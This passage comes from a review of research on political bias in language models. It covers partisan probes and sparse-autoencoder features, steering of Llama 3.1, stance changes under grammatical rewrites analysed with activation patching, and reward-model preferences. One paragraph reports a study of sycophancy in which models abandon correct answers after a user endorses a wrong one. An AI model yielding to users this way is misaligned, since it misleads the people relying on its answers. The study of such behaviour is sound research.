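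Yet the activations for these prompts had an average partisan score of 0.169, and nearly all were on the Republican side of zero. Tweets by Republican politicians averaged 0.080, and those by Democratic politicians averaged −0.086. The model was about to give balanced answers, so it is hard to accept a score further right than the average Republican tweet as a literal measure of its politics.

To find the source of the score, Tam used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats such a network as a set of linear probes without known labels. Tam trained hers on the congressional tweets, with 32,768 features of which only 64 could be active at once. It represents an activation as

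h = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + ε,

where b is a constant called the decoder bias, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and ε is the error. The partisan score is h · ω̂, so it splits into the same three parts:

| Part of the score | Average over 84 prompts |
|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 |
| Features | 0.041 |
| Error | 0.013 |
| Total | 0.169 |

The decoder bias is a baseline that the network learned together with its features, and it need not equal the average position of congressional tweets along the partisan direction. Tam explains it as that average, but this cannot be right if the scores are on the same scale, because the average of all the tweets must lie between −0.086 and 0.080.

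The bias also can't explain why the prompts scored higher than the tweets, because the network adds the same 0.114 to both. Republican tweets averaged 0.080, so the features and the error together must have lowered their score by 0.034 on average. They raised the prompts' score by 0.054. The difference between the prompts and Republican tweets therefore comes entirely from the features and the error, although the bias makes up 68% of the prompts' total score.

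### The feature with numbered lists

One feature, number 32143, supplied 79.4% of the feature part. It was the largest contributor on every prompt except the one about steak. To find out what it represented, Tam read the 20 tweets that activated it most. Their subjects ranged from the Afghanistan withdrawal to fentanyl, but they shared a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, and the tone of an official inquiry. She concluded that the feature encodes a formal register. By her account, further training had taught the model to write formally, and the probe classifies formal writing as Republican because Republicans used that format more often in the tweets.

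If she is right, the partisan score partly measures style. Her account would explain why the feature is active on prompts about evolution as well as abortion. Tam had picked out five features whose top tweets read like partisan policy talk, and none was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 prompts, which also fits her account.

However, 79.4% overstates the feature's importance. On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the score to the right by 0.232 in total, and about 30 pushed it to the left by 0.191. The 0.041 in the table is the difference. Feature 32143 contributed about 0.03, which is most of that difference but only 14% of the push to the right and 19% of the whole score. The prompts also scored 0.089 higher than Republican tweets, and the feature explains at most about a third of that gap. The other features on the right remain largely unexplained, and some may carry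 political content outside the five that Tam examined.

The label is also uncertain. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets (90%). For feature 12677, which Tam counted as policy content, 28 of the top 30 tweets (93%) came from one party. The two features have similar party splits, so the distinction between them depends on her reading of the tweets. That reading could be correct and still miss what activates the feature in other text. In the base model, the version before Meta's instruction training, feature 12677 was active on prompts about abortion but also on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car.

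Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show a related problem with naming a feature after the texts that activate it most. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, one feature was most active in the model's disclaimers that it is an AI. Pushing against that feature reduced disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, and the text remained fluent. But it also made the model write as "we" in every answer, compared with 6% before, an effect that could not be inferred from the feature's label.

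The steak prompt also fits Tam's account poorly. The model answered it with a numbered list, the format the feature supposedly encodes, yet this was the one prompt where the feature was not the largest contributor. The scores come from the prompts, which contain no lists, so the feature would have to reflect a style the model is about to use. A simple test would be whether the feature's strength predicts how many numbered items the answer contains.

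The best test would be to rewrite tweets so that format and position vary separately. If feature 32143 encodes format, turning a casual Democratic tweet into a numbered list should activate it, and reversing the tweet's position should make no difference. Tam did not run such a test. The dictionary was trained on tweets, where formal numbered lists are unusual. A dictionary trained on parliamentary reports, where everyone writes that way, might have no feature for it.

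### Why single features moved the text less

Tam's second study appears to contradict her first. In the second, she steered the base and Instruct models along single features, and the base model's text shifted while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. She concluded that after Meta's further training, partisan directions no longer had a causal effect on the text. In the first study, however, steering the Instruct model along the full direction had reversed its position on Medicare.

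The two studies used pushes of similar strength. The second used 3 and 6 units in either direction. The first used 15–30% of the activation length, which would be roughly 5 to 10 units, given the average length of about 35 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured in the same model, one layer later. It could be less, because their average covers prompt tokens, and activations in another model were shorter during text generation.

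The directions differed much more. The table shows how far a push of +6 moved the partisan score.

| Direction | Tam's label | Change in score | Size relative to full direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probe direction | – | 12.00 | 100% |
| 9036 | Anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 | 12% |
| 19268 | Progressive advocacy | −1.28 | 11% |
| 25717 | Style of talk on energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 | 11% |
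| 9202 | Institutional voice | −1.16 | 10% |
| 32143 | Formal discourse | 0.44 | 4% |

Adding 6 units of a direction of length 1 should raise the score along it by 6, and the alignment that Tam reports for feature 32143 implies a rise of 0.16. The absolute figures match neither value, and no single change of scale explains both discrepancies. It is still clear that each feature is nearly at right angles to the partisan direction. Feature 9036 would need a push of about 49 units, longer than the activation itself, to move the score as far as the full direction did. The Instruct model's resistance to single features is therefore consistent with its response to the full direction.

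The table also suggests that the full direction may not represent political positions alone. Two of the features that Tam classed as register move the score almost as much as the two she classed as policy. Her classification is debatable, since energy, taxes and spending are subjects rather than ways of writing. But if the labels are roughly right, a push along the full direction changes position and register together, which fits the mixed results of the first study.

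Weak steering can't explain everything, because the same push along feature 9036 did affect the base model. It called federal diversity programmes "a joke", whereas without steering it had called them a good idea. The Instruct model only described their purpose. The examples for feature 19268 are less persuasive, because the base model defended the programmes and called abortion a right both with and without steering.

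The two studies may have formatted their prompts for the Instruct model differently. In the first study, the model continued the unfinished sentence, as a base model would. In the second, it usually began a new response, as a chatbot does. This suggests that only the second study used the special markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. If so, the chat format may have contributed to the neutral answers. It could also help explain the narrow range of scores, since if Tam took the activations at the end of the prompt, they would all come from the same marker.

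Other evidence also suggests that the link is not completely severed. Using a different dictionary, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the same Instruct model by 10 units along one feature associated with an encyclopedic style of writing about science and AI. Between 50% and 80% of its answers on unrelated tasks, such as a soup recipe, then contained that style's vocabulary, and most remained fluent. A single feature can evidently change how this model writes, though this one was not political.

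The most useful comparison would be the text that the Instruct model produced in the second study under the full direction. Tam included that direction as a control, with the same 12 prompts and strengths, but her published examples cover only features 9036 and 19268. Examples for feature 32143 would be almost as useful. If pushing along that feature turned casual answers into numbered lists without changing the positions they took, that would be direct evidence for her label.

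### Votes instead of tweets

Researchers can also find a partisan direction without using anything that politicians wrote. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, labeled 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the Congress of 2019–2021, with DW-NOMINATE scores. Political scientists calculate these scores from voting records, and they run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and ended just before the statement began. The prompts differed only in the name.

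The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the small units within a layer that pass information between tokens. In three models with 7 billion parameters, the best probes predicted the order of the politicians' voting scores with a correlation of about 0.85, compared with roughly 0.15 for shuffled scores. Much of this correlation comes from party membership. If the parties were equal in size and their scores did not overlap, a probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each at random would reach 0.75.

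The same probes predicted the slant of 400 news outlets from prompts that named the outlet, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, which is harder to explain by memorised voting scores. But a name can evoke a way of speaking as well as a set of positions, and the model was about to write in the politician's voice. Using voting labels keeps the style of real texts out of the probes' training data, but the activations may still reflect style.

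Tam prefers tweets to voting scores because a voting score "carries no information on how partisans talk", and a language model produces talk. This is a good reason to use tweets to find everything that makes a text sound partisan. But the lack of information about how partisans talk is a reason to prefer votes for separating stance from style.

Kim and colleagues then steered the models along these directions and had GPT-4o rate 1,134 short essays from "strongly conservative" to "strongly liberal". On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people. Steering strength correlated with the rating at 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.40 for the other two models. A single rating can't show whether an essay changed its position or only sounded different. Steering in the liberal direction also made essays on gun control and climate change longer, so using labels derived from votes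 did not prevent steering from changing style.

A probe's scores for individual words can also reflect the views a text discusses, even when the text takes no side. In a balanced essay on immigration, one probe scored "those who support immigration argue" and the points that followed as liberal, and the opposing arguments as conservative.

### Separate political dimensions

A single left-right direction can also mix different political questions, since a person may favour both economic redistribution and strict policing. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses four dimensions, covering the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and society. GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements for each of 970 news headlines, and the researchers used the differences between them to find directions in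 eight models.

In an early layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the directions for economic equality (left-wing) and civil authority (right-wing) had a similarity of 0.85, where 1 means identical. Twenty layers later, the similarity was −0.17. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the model separating two political concepts that earlier layers did not distinguish. The early similarity could also come from a shared style, because GPT-4o wrote all the statements and may have phrased both kinds similarly.

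Hu and colleagues used left and right statements about the same event, so a probe is less able to tell the sides apart by each party's favourite subjects than it would be with tweets. But they did not control length, tone or hedging, so the direction can still reflect GPT-4o's habits in imitating each side.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) were more exposed to this problem in *Steering Towards Fairness*. They built pairs of opposing prompts from the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, and kept only pairs that a language model represented as very different in overall meaning. The two sides therefore probably differ in more than their position. They also measured political bias partly by counting words from lists, such as "equality" for progressive answers and "traditional" for conservative ones. "High earners should pay more tax" would count as neutral because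 it contains none of the listed words, and replacing "equality" with a synonym would make an answer appear less biased.

Making a model choose from fixed answers removes style from its output. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Tam's studies. They had it respond to the Political Compass's 62 statements by choosing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They steered it using differences between average activations at 256 attention heads, rather than a probe's weights. In English, the model's answers moved in the intended direction with all 11 wordings of the instructions.

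A choice between four options has no register to change, so this is clearer evidence than Tam's completions that steering can alter the positions Llama 3.1 expresses, although critics doubt that forced choices reflect how chatbots normally answer. The direction could still affect style, because a shift towards formal writing would not show up in these answers. The method also had limits in other languages. In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers left about 33 of the 62 statements without a usable answer, compared with fewer than one before steering.

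## Six grammatical rewrites of policy statements

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, rewrote political statements in six ways and asked four language models to rate their agreement with each version on a fixed scale, which kept the form of the reply the same while the wording changed. They then used activation patching to find where in the network a changed answer arose. The study varies the style of the prompt and measures the model's agreement with it, but doesn't measure the stance or style of text the model writes freely.

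### One statement in seven forms

The 239 statements come from ProbVAA, which Ceron, Falk and colleagues built from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries (*Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, 2024). Voters use these questionnaires to compare their views with those of the parties. ProbVAA already included two reversed versions of each statement, one made by adding "not" and one by changing some other word.

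Huang and colleagues added four rewrites that should keep the meaning. One switches between active and passive voice. Two are *cleft sentences*, which split a sentence into two clauses to emphasise one part. The last is a *support-verb construction*, which replaces a verb with a weaker verb and a noun. Every version of the example below also ended with "upon entry".

| Rewrite | Intended meaning | Example |
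|---|---|---|
| Original | – | Organizers of events should be able to request a vaccination certificate |
| Negation | Reversed | Organizers of events should not be able to request a vaccination certificate |
| Opposite | Reversed | Organizers of events should be unable to request a vaccination certificate |
| Passive | Same | Vaccination certificate should be able to be requested by organizers of events |
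| It-cleft | Same | It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request |
| Wh-cleft | Same | What the organizers of events should be able to request is a vaccination certificate |
| Support verb | Same | Organizers of events should be able to make a request for a vaccination certificate |

Not every statement allows every change, so there are 238 wh-clefts and 236 it-clefts but only 194 changes of voice and 122 support-verb constructions. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote the four new kinds of rewrite. The researchers checked all the results by hand because such models can change a text's meaning when they rewrite it.

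Even so, the clefts do not mean exactly the same thing as the original. The it-cleft suggests that a vaccination certificate is the only thing organisers should be able to request. Both clefts also presuppose that organisers should be able to request something, so someone who thinks they should not be able to request anything might reject a cleft more firmly than the plain sentence. Huang and colleagues concede that small changes of meaning may remain.

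### From thirty digits to a stance

The prompt told the model that it was a voter and asked for a single digit, from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers sampled 30 answers to each prompt and converted each digit d to a score

s = (d − 4)/3,

which runs from −1 to 1. They then drew 1,000 random resamples of the 30 scores to get a 95% confidence interval for the average. A model has a clear leaning only if the whole interval lies outside the range from −0.1 to 0.1, which means above 4.3 or below 3.7 on the original scale. This is a fairly low bar. A model that answers 5 in half its samples and 4 in the other half just passes it.

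The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the answer switches between clear agreement and clear disagreement when the rewrite keeps the meaning, or stays on the same side when the rewrite reverses it. The calculation excludes pairs in which either version lacks a clear leaning, so a fall from 7 to 4 never counts as a flip. When the rewrite keeps the meaning, a fall from 7 to 5 doesn't count either, but a fall from 4.5 to 3.5 can.

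### Content, wording and noise

To capture shifts of every size, Huang and colleagues also split the variation in the answers into three parts, with a method from Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. For each statement, let A be the average answer to the original, B the average answer to the rewrite, and M the midpoint of A and B. Then

PS = variance of M across statements,

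AS = average of (A − B)²/2 across statements,

MU = average variance of the 30 answers to one prompt.

PS ("purpose sensitivity") reflects what the statements are about, AS ("articulation sensitivity") reflects how they are worded, and MU ("model uncertainty") is sampling noise. Kunievsky and Evans scale the three parts to sum to 1, whereas Huang and colleagues leave them as variances, which are not shares of a total.

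For it-clefts and the model Gemma-3-4B, PS is 2.29, AS is 0.76 and MU is 0.09. Doubling each figure and taking the square root converts it to points on the seven-point scale:

- content: √(2 × 2.29) = 2.14
- wording: √(2 × 0.76) = 1.23
- noise: √(2 × 0.09) = 0.42

The root-mean-square gap is 2.14 points between two different statements, 1.23 between a statement and its it-cleft, and 0.42 between two samples from the same prompt. This measure gives large gaps extra weight, so the it-cleft figure would also be 1.23 if one statement in ten moved by 3.9 points and the rest did not move.

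The next table gives the range for each model. The flip rates cover all six rewrites, and the wording and content figures cover the four that keep the meaning.

| Model | Clear leanings | Flip rate | Wording, in points | Content, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | nearly all | 3.5–27.0% | 0.63–1.23 | 2.10–2.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | just over half | 0–19.0% | 0.53–0.92 | 1.61–1.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54–68% | 0–23.0% | 0.58–0.89 | 1.28–1.41 |
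| Qwen3-14B | 40–56% | 0–14.3% | 0.28–0.60 | 0.99–1.03 |

Content mattered more than wording in every model, but the wording effect was too large to be sampling noise. Support-verb constructions had the least effect and it-clefts the most.

When the wording changed, the larger model in each family flipped less often and moved less. This is partly because the larger models' answers varied less overall. For it-clefts, AS is about a third of PS in both Gemma models, so the larger one was no less sensitive to wording relative to content. In the Qwen models, the ratio of AS to PS fell from 0.47 in the smaller model to 0.37 in the larger one.

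The rule about clear leanings also excluded more pairs for the larger models, which Huang and colleagues describe as more often neutral or uncertain. Qwen3-14B is more likely neutral than uncertain. Its repeated answers hardly varied (MU was between 0.04 and 0.06), so most of its unclear results were probably a steady 4. A steady 4 may not be a moderate opinion, however. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the same two model families on the Political Compass in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, and they warn that a score near the centre can also mean that a model barely responds to the content.

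Outside politics, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, reworded test questions for 23 models, including several from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, and found that larger models were not consistently more robust to the changes. On a multiple-choice exam, changing sentence structure lowered accuracy by 1.64 points on average, while substituting synonyms lowered it by 7.72. Some synonyms did not preserve the meaning of technical terms, which may partly explain the larger drop. For example, "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities".

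### Why reversed statements are harder to read

The two reversing rewrites had the strongest effects. For Gemma-3-4B, the wording figure was 1.74 points for negations and 2.06 for opposites. A model that moves from 6 to 2 after a negation has responded correctly, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how their formula allows for this. They probably mirrored the reversed scores first, turning a 2 into a 6. Without mirroring, the two answers of a model that understood negation would average about 4 for every statement, and PS would be close to zero. PS was 1.48 for a model that flipped on at most 27% of pairs.

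Huang and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully grasp negations and opposites, but a general tendency to agree or disagree could produce the same figures. Suppose a model understands every negation but adds 0.8 points to every answer. A statement that deserves a 6 gets 6.8, and its negation, which deserves a 2, gets 2.8. Reversing the scale turns the 2.8 into 5.2, which leaves a gap of 1.6 points, about what Gemma-3-12B showed (1.58 to 1.64).

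Such habits are common. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that putting questions into a yes-or-no format significantly changed models' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models still have extreme preferences for one answer, some for "yes" and others for "no".

The earlier ProbVAA tests showed that people are not fully consistent about negations either. Ceron and colleagues gave six students and six models 50 of the statements, each with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite. They used kappa to measure agreement between the answers to each pair; it comes close to −1 when every answer is reversed.

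| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The largest Llama 2 model matched the students on paraphrases but did much worse than they did on reversals. A flip rate of zero is too strict a standard for negations, since the students did not reach it. No human figures exist for clefts and passives, so it is unclear how much a person's agreement would also shift.

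The ChatGPT paraphrases in ProbVAA could change vocabulary, word order and emphasis together, and might even swap one politically loaded term for another. The newer rewrites change the grammar but keep most of the words, so a shift is easier to trace to a particular construction. However, Huang and colleagues had to compare rewrites with different origins, because native speakers wrote the negations and opposites and a translation program then put them into English. They list this as a limitation but think it is unlikely to explain the larger effects of reversal.

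They also combined rewrites in pairs, and some results suggest that grammar and negation interact. In Gemma-3-12B, a wh-cleft combined with a passive flipped 0.9% of answers, and one combined with a support verb flipped none. A wh-cleft combined with a negation flipped 33.0%, although no single rewrite flipped more than 19.0%. In Qwen3-4B, the same combination flipped 48.3%, close to chance. Evidently, a form that hardly changes the stance by itself can make a reversal harder to process, much as hedging changed the effect of stance in the minimum-wage table. Some of these sentences may simply be ambiguous, since "what organisers should not be able to request" can leave a reader unsure what the speaker opposes.

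### How activation patching works

Flip rates show that a rewrite changed an answer, but not where in the network the change happened. Activation patching addresses this with three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates them with a factual question. In the "clean" run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. In the "corrupted" run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation was enough to restore the clean answer.

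In the political study, the original statement is the clean prompt and the rewrite is the corrupted one. At every layer, Huang and colleagues tried three replacements: the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (which processes each token separately), and the output of the whole layer, or block. They patched only the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its digit. Rewrites often differ in length from the original, so the earlier tokens do not line up.

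They compared the model's probabilities for the seven digits before and after each patch. The distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is

W(p, q) = Σ |P(d) − Q(d)|,

where P(d) and Q(d) are the probabilities of an answer of d or lower, and the sum runs over the seven digits. Moving all the probability from 6 to 3 counts as a distance of 3, and moving it from 6 to 5 as a distance of 1. The restoration score is

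R = 1 − W(original, patched) / W(original, rewrite).

Suppose the original always gets a 6 and the rewrite always gets a 3. A patch that raises the answer to 5 has R = 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and one that lowers it to 2 has R = 1 − 4/3 = −0.33. Middling scores are harder to interpret. If the rewrite gets a 2 instead of a 3, a patch that produces a neutral 4 scores 0.5 without restoring the original opinion. This happened in the larger models, where patching attention or MLP outputs mostly moved answers towards neutral.

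The researchers left out rewrites that caused very few flips. For example, support verbs in Gemma-3-4B had a flip rate of 3.5% on at most 122 pairs, or about four cases. They kept the other five rewrites for Gemma-3-4B; negations, opposites and it-clefts for Qwen3-4B; and only the two reversing rewrites for the larger models.

In all four models, replacing the block output in the middle and late layers restored the original answer best. Some of this result is guaranteed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the running total of a network's outputs at the last token as a full bottleneck for the computation there. The model calculates its digit from the last block's output at that token, so replacing that output must give R = 1 for any pair of prompts. In the earliest layers, the last token holds little information about the statement, so a patch there can have little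 effect. The score must therefore rise from about 0 to 1 somewhere, and only the layer where it rises is informative.

### The same layers for wording and for meaning

For the reversing rewrites, Huang and colleagues patched the pairs in which the model had correctly changed sides, because patching requires a difference to restore. The two groups of rewrites therefore involve different kinds of change. When a negation moves an answer from agreement to disagreement, the model has responded properly to a new meaning, whereas a cleft that does so has changed the answer through its form, or through a slight change of meaning that came with the form.

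Yet patching pointed to broadly similar layers for both. Huang and colleagues infer that once a rewrite has changed the judgement, largely the same machinery carries the change to the final digit. The patching results showed where a shift is carried but not whether wording or meaning caused it, so an auditor who saw only the restoration scores could not tell a correct response to "not" from an unwanted response to a cleft.

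Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the method has this limit. A successful patch locates activations that deal with whatever differs between the two prompts. If an it-cleft changes both the grammar and the implied meaning, the patch restores both. A late activation has also received clean information from all the earlier layers at its position, so patching it can restore an answer it did little to form. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make a similar point about components that only collect or amplify signals from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues state that they found places sufficient to restore the answer, not the origin of the sensitivity to rewrites.

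Patching can separate two causes if the experiment includes a suitable comparison. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines why models give up a correct answer when a user states a wrong one. Questions such as "which element is this?" had four lettered options. In one version, the user endorsed a wrong letter and the model chose it too. In a control version, nobody gave an opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of two options so that the correct answer had a new letter. The model's output changed in both versions, because of the user's opinion in the first and the new letter in the second.

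In Llama 3.1 8B, clean activations from layer 17 onwards restored the original letter in both versions. Those from about layer 12 to layer 16 restored it only in the version where the user had given an opinion, so these layers carried the user's influence, while the later ones carried any changed answer. The difference was even clearer in individual attention heads. The correlation between a head's effects in the two versions was only 0.26 before layer 17, compared with 0.85 in the later layers.

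Comparing clefts with negations in the policy statements revealed no such early stage. There may be none, or the search may have been too coarse. Huang and colleagues patched whole layers and sublayers at a single token, and their averages for clefts and negations come from different sets of statements. A closer test would take statements that both a cleft and a negation move from, say, 6 to 2, and compare the effects of individual heads. It could also patch the words of the statement itself, where a difference in grammar would first appear, if the researchers could align sentences of unequal length.

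Patching one place at a time can also miss components that work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that such an experiment generally cannot test whether a component keeps its effect once an earlier component changes. The problem can be small. When they measured it directly on a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier component altered the later one's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. Nobody has measured this for political answers, where the high flip rates for negated clefts suggest that interactions could matter more.

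Huang and colleagues tested four small open models from two families, in English, with one collection of statements and one answer format, a single digit. Their results do not show whether the rewrites would change what a model argues in a longer answer.

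## Reward models: liking a position or liking a way of writing

Developers train many chatbots with a *reward model*, a language model adapted to give each answer a single number for quality. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Most reward models follow the formula

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ turns their difference into a probability. A difference of 0.5, for example, gives 62%. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, so anything that raises a score can spread to its answers, whether it is a position or a way of writing.

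### Higher scores for left-leaning statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, compared the scores that reward models gave to opposing political statements. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each pair on a single topic, which the researchers released as TwinViews-13k. One pair sets a woman's right to choose an abortion against the view that abortion should be illegal. Three public reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and method.

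The raters' own politics could explain this result, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each of four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions that invite common falsehoods, and simple facts written by language models. They first removed the few political items, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements still scored higher.

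A regression then estimated the gap for each topic by predicting a statement's reward from the model, the topic, the statement's leaning, and the interaction between topic and leaning. A topic's gap is the overall coefficient for leaning plus the coefficient for that topic's interaction with leaning. The table gives the gaps for six topics. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns are on different scales.

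| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues published the coefficients separately and described a positive topic coefficient as a conservative skew, which can mislead. For immigration, the coefficient in the preference-trained models is +0.167, but left-leaning statements still scored higher. The +0.13 for taxation is uncertain because it combines two coefficients with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

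### What the word-sequence baseline ruled out

Matching statements by topic stops a reward model from favouring one side merely because it scores any text about, say, the environment highly, but matching does less to control style. The paper states that GPT-3.5 was told to keep the statements in a pair similar in style and length, but the prompt in its appendix contains no such request. In a pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is about benefits, namely jobs and "a more sustainable future", while the right-leaning one is about subsidies that "distort the market and waste taxpayer money". A reward model that scores cheerful sentences higher would favour the left-leaning statement here, whatever its response to the policy. Other pairs are more even in tone, such as one on business regulation in which both statements are about benefits.

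Style also affected the researchers' check of the political labels. A small language model, Gemma 2B, gave the correct side an average probability of 0.81 for left-leaning statements and about 0.65 for right-leaning ones. Few of the statements with the lowest probabilities were clearly mislabeled. More often, they expressed one side's view in the other side's style. One example defends parents' "freedom to choose early childhood education options", which Fulay and colleagues describe as a conservative belief in language more typical of the left.

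They tested one stylistic explanation for the models trained on truth. If "not" is more common in false statements and also in right-leaning ones, a model that learns to lower the score for "not" will lower the scores of right-leaning statements too. The researchers therefore trained a naive Bayes classifier on each of the four collections. It adds up the evidence from every sequence g of one, two or three words:

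score = log [P(true) / P(false)] + Σ log [P(g | true) / P(g | false)].

This classifier starts with no knowledge of language, so any gap between its scores for left-leaning and right-leaning text must come from word sequences that correlate with truth or falsehood in the collection. On the generated facts, its gap resembled that of the Pythia models, so wording may well explain their result on that collection. On the other three collections, its gaps had no clear relationship to the Pythia models' gaps in size or direction.

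Simple word habits in those three collections are therefore an unlikely cause of the left-leaning scores. Tone and register remain possible causes, because the classifier can't use phrases that were absent from its training data, and science questions without political items contain few of the phrases in TwinViews. The Pythia models had already learned from a lot of other text, so they could generalise from one phrase to others with a similar tone. The baseline also didn't cover the three preference-trained models, which learned from people who may simply like a pleasant tone.

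Fixed answer options leave less room for differences in style. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle converted the scores to percentages with

P(answer) = exp(r) / Σ exp(r),

where the sum covers all the options, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models agreed best with people from the South who had less formal education, and poorly with groups at the political extremes. Two of the models, UltraRM and one from the OpenAssistant project, also appear in Fulay and colleagues' study, where they favoured the left.

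Both results can be right, because Elle measured closeness to a group's answers rather than a direction. If a model gives all the options similar scores, the percentages come out nearly equal, so the closest group is the one whose members disagree most with one another.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Pairs of separately written statements usually differ in more than one way, so counterfactual rewrites of a single text better isolate the effect of one attribute. Language models can produce these rewrites easily, but they also tend to fix typos and smooth out clumsy phrasing. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to correct for such off-target changes.

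Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model favours blunt answers. A language model rewrites a hedged answer to be blunt, then rewrites the blunt version to be hedged again. The rewards in this example are invented.

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hedged original | 1.0 |
| Blunt rewrite | 1.6 |
| Rewritten back to hedged | 1.4 |

The corrected effect of bluntness is 0.2, the difference between the blunt rewrite's score of 1.6 and the hedged rewrite's 1.4. Comparing the blunt rewrite with the original gives 0.6, but the rewriting must have improved something besides bluntness, because the hedged rewrite scores 0.4 more than the original, which is also hedged. Both rewrites contain that other improvement, so comparing them with each other removes it.

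In general, let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of text y that has the attribute, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it, and R the reward. The effect for one text is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original lacks the attribute,

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has it.

The estimated effect of the attribute is the average of δ over all the texts. Researchers can also average over only the hedged originals or only the blunt ones, since making a hedged answer blunt may have a larger or smaller effect than making a blunt answer hedged.

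Reber and colleagues compared this estimator with two simpler ones. The *single-rewrite* estimator, which gave 0.6 in the example, compares each original with its first rewrite. Their *naive* estimator uses no rewrites. It subtracts the average reward of texts without the attribute from the average reward of texts with it, so any other difference between the two groups becomes part of the estimated effect.

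They proved that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The off-target changes must follow the same distribution in both directions, so the rewriter can't be more likely to fix typos when it makes a text blunt than when it makes it hedged. The reward must also be a sum of two parts,

R = R₁(attribute, fixed features) + R₂(features the rewriter may change),

so that polish adds the same amount to blunt and hedged texts. The second part then has the same average in both rewrites and disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for the method to work, and don't argue that real rewriters and reward models always meet them.

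### Typos, length and other tests

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed attributes whose true effect they knew. Starting with a vowel should not affect a film review's reward, so they used that attribute and added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to start with a consonant or a vowel, and corrected the typos without being asked. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did the second, which started with a vowel again. For this review, the single-rewrite estimator puts the vowel's effect at −2.0, and double rewriting puts it at 0. As the researchers misspelt more of the words, both simpler estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

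Another test used a sentiment classifier instead of a reward model and estimated the effect of length, which should hardly affect the classifier's output. The researchers gradually changed the mix of about 9,000 film reviews. At first, half of the reviews in each sentiment group were long. By the end, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate changed with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the corrected estimate barely moved.

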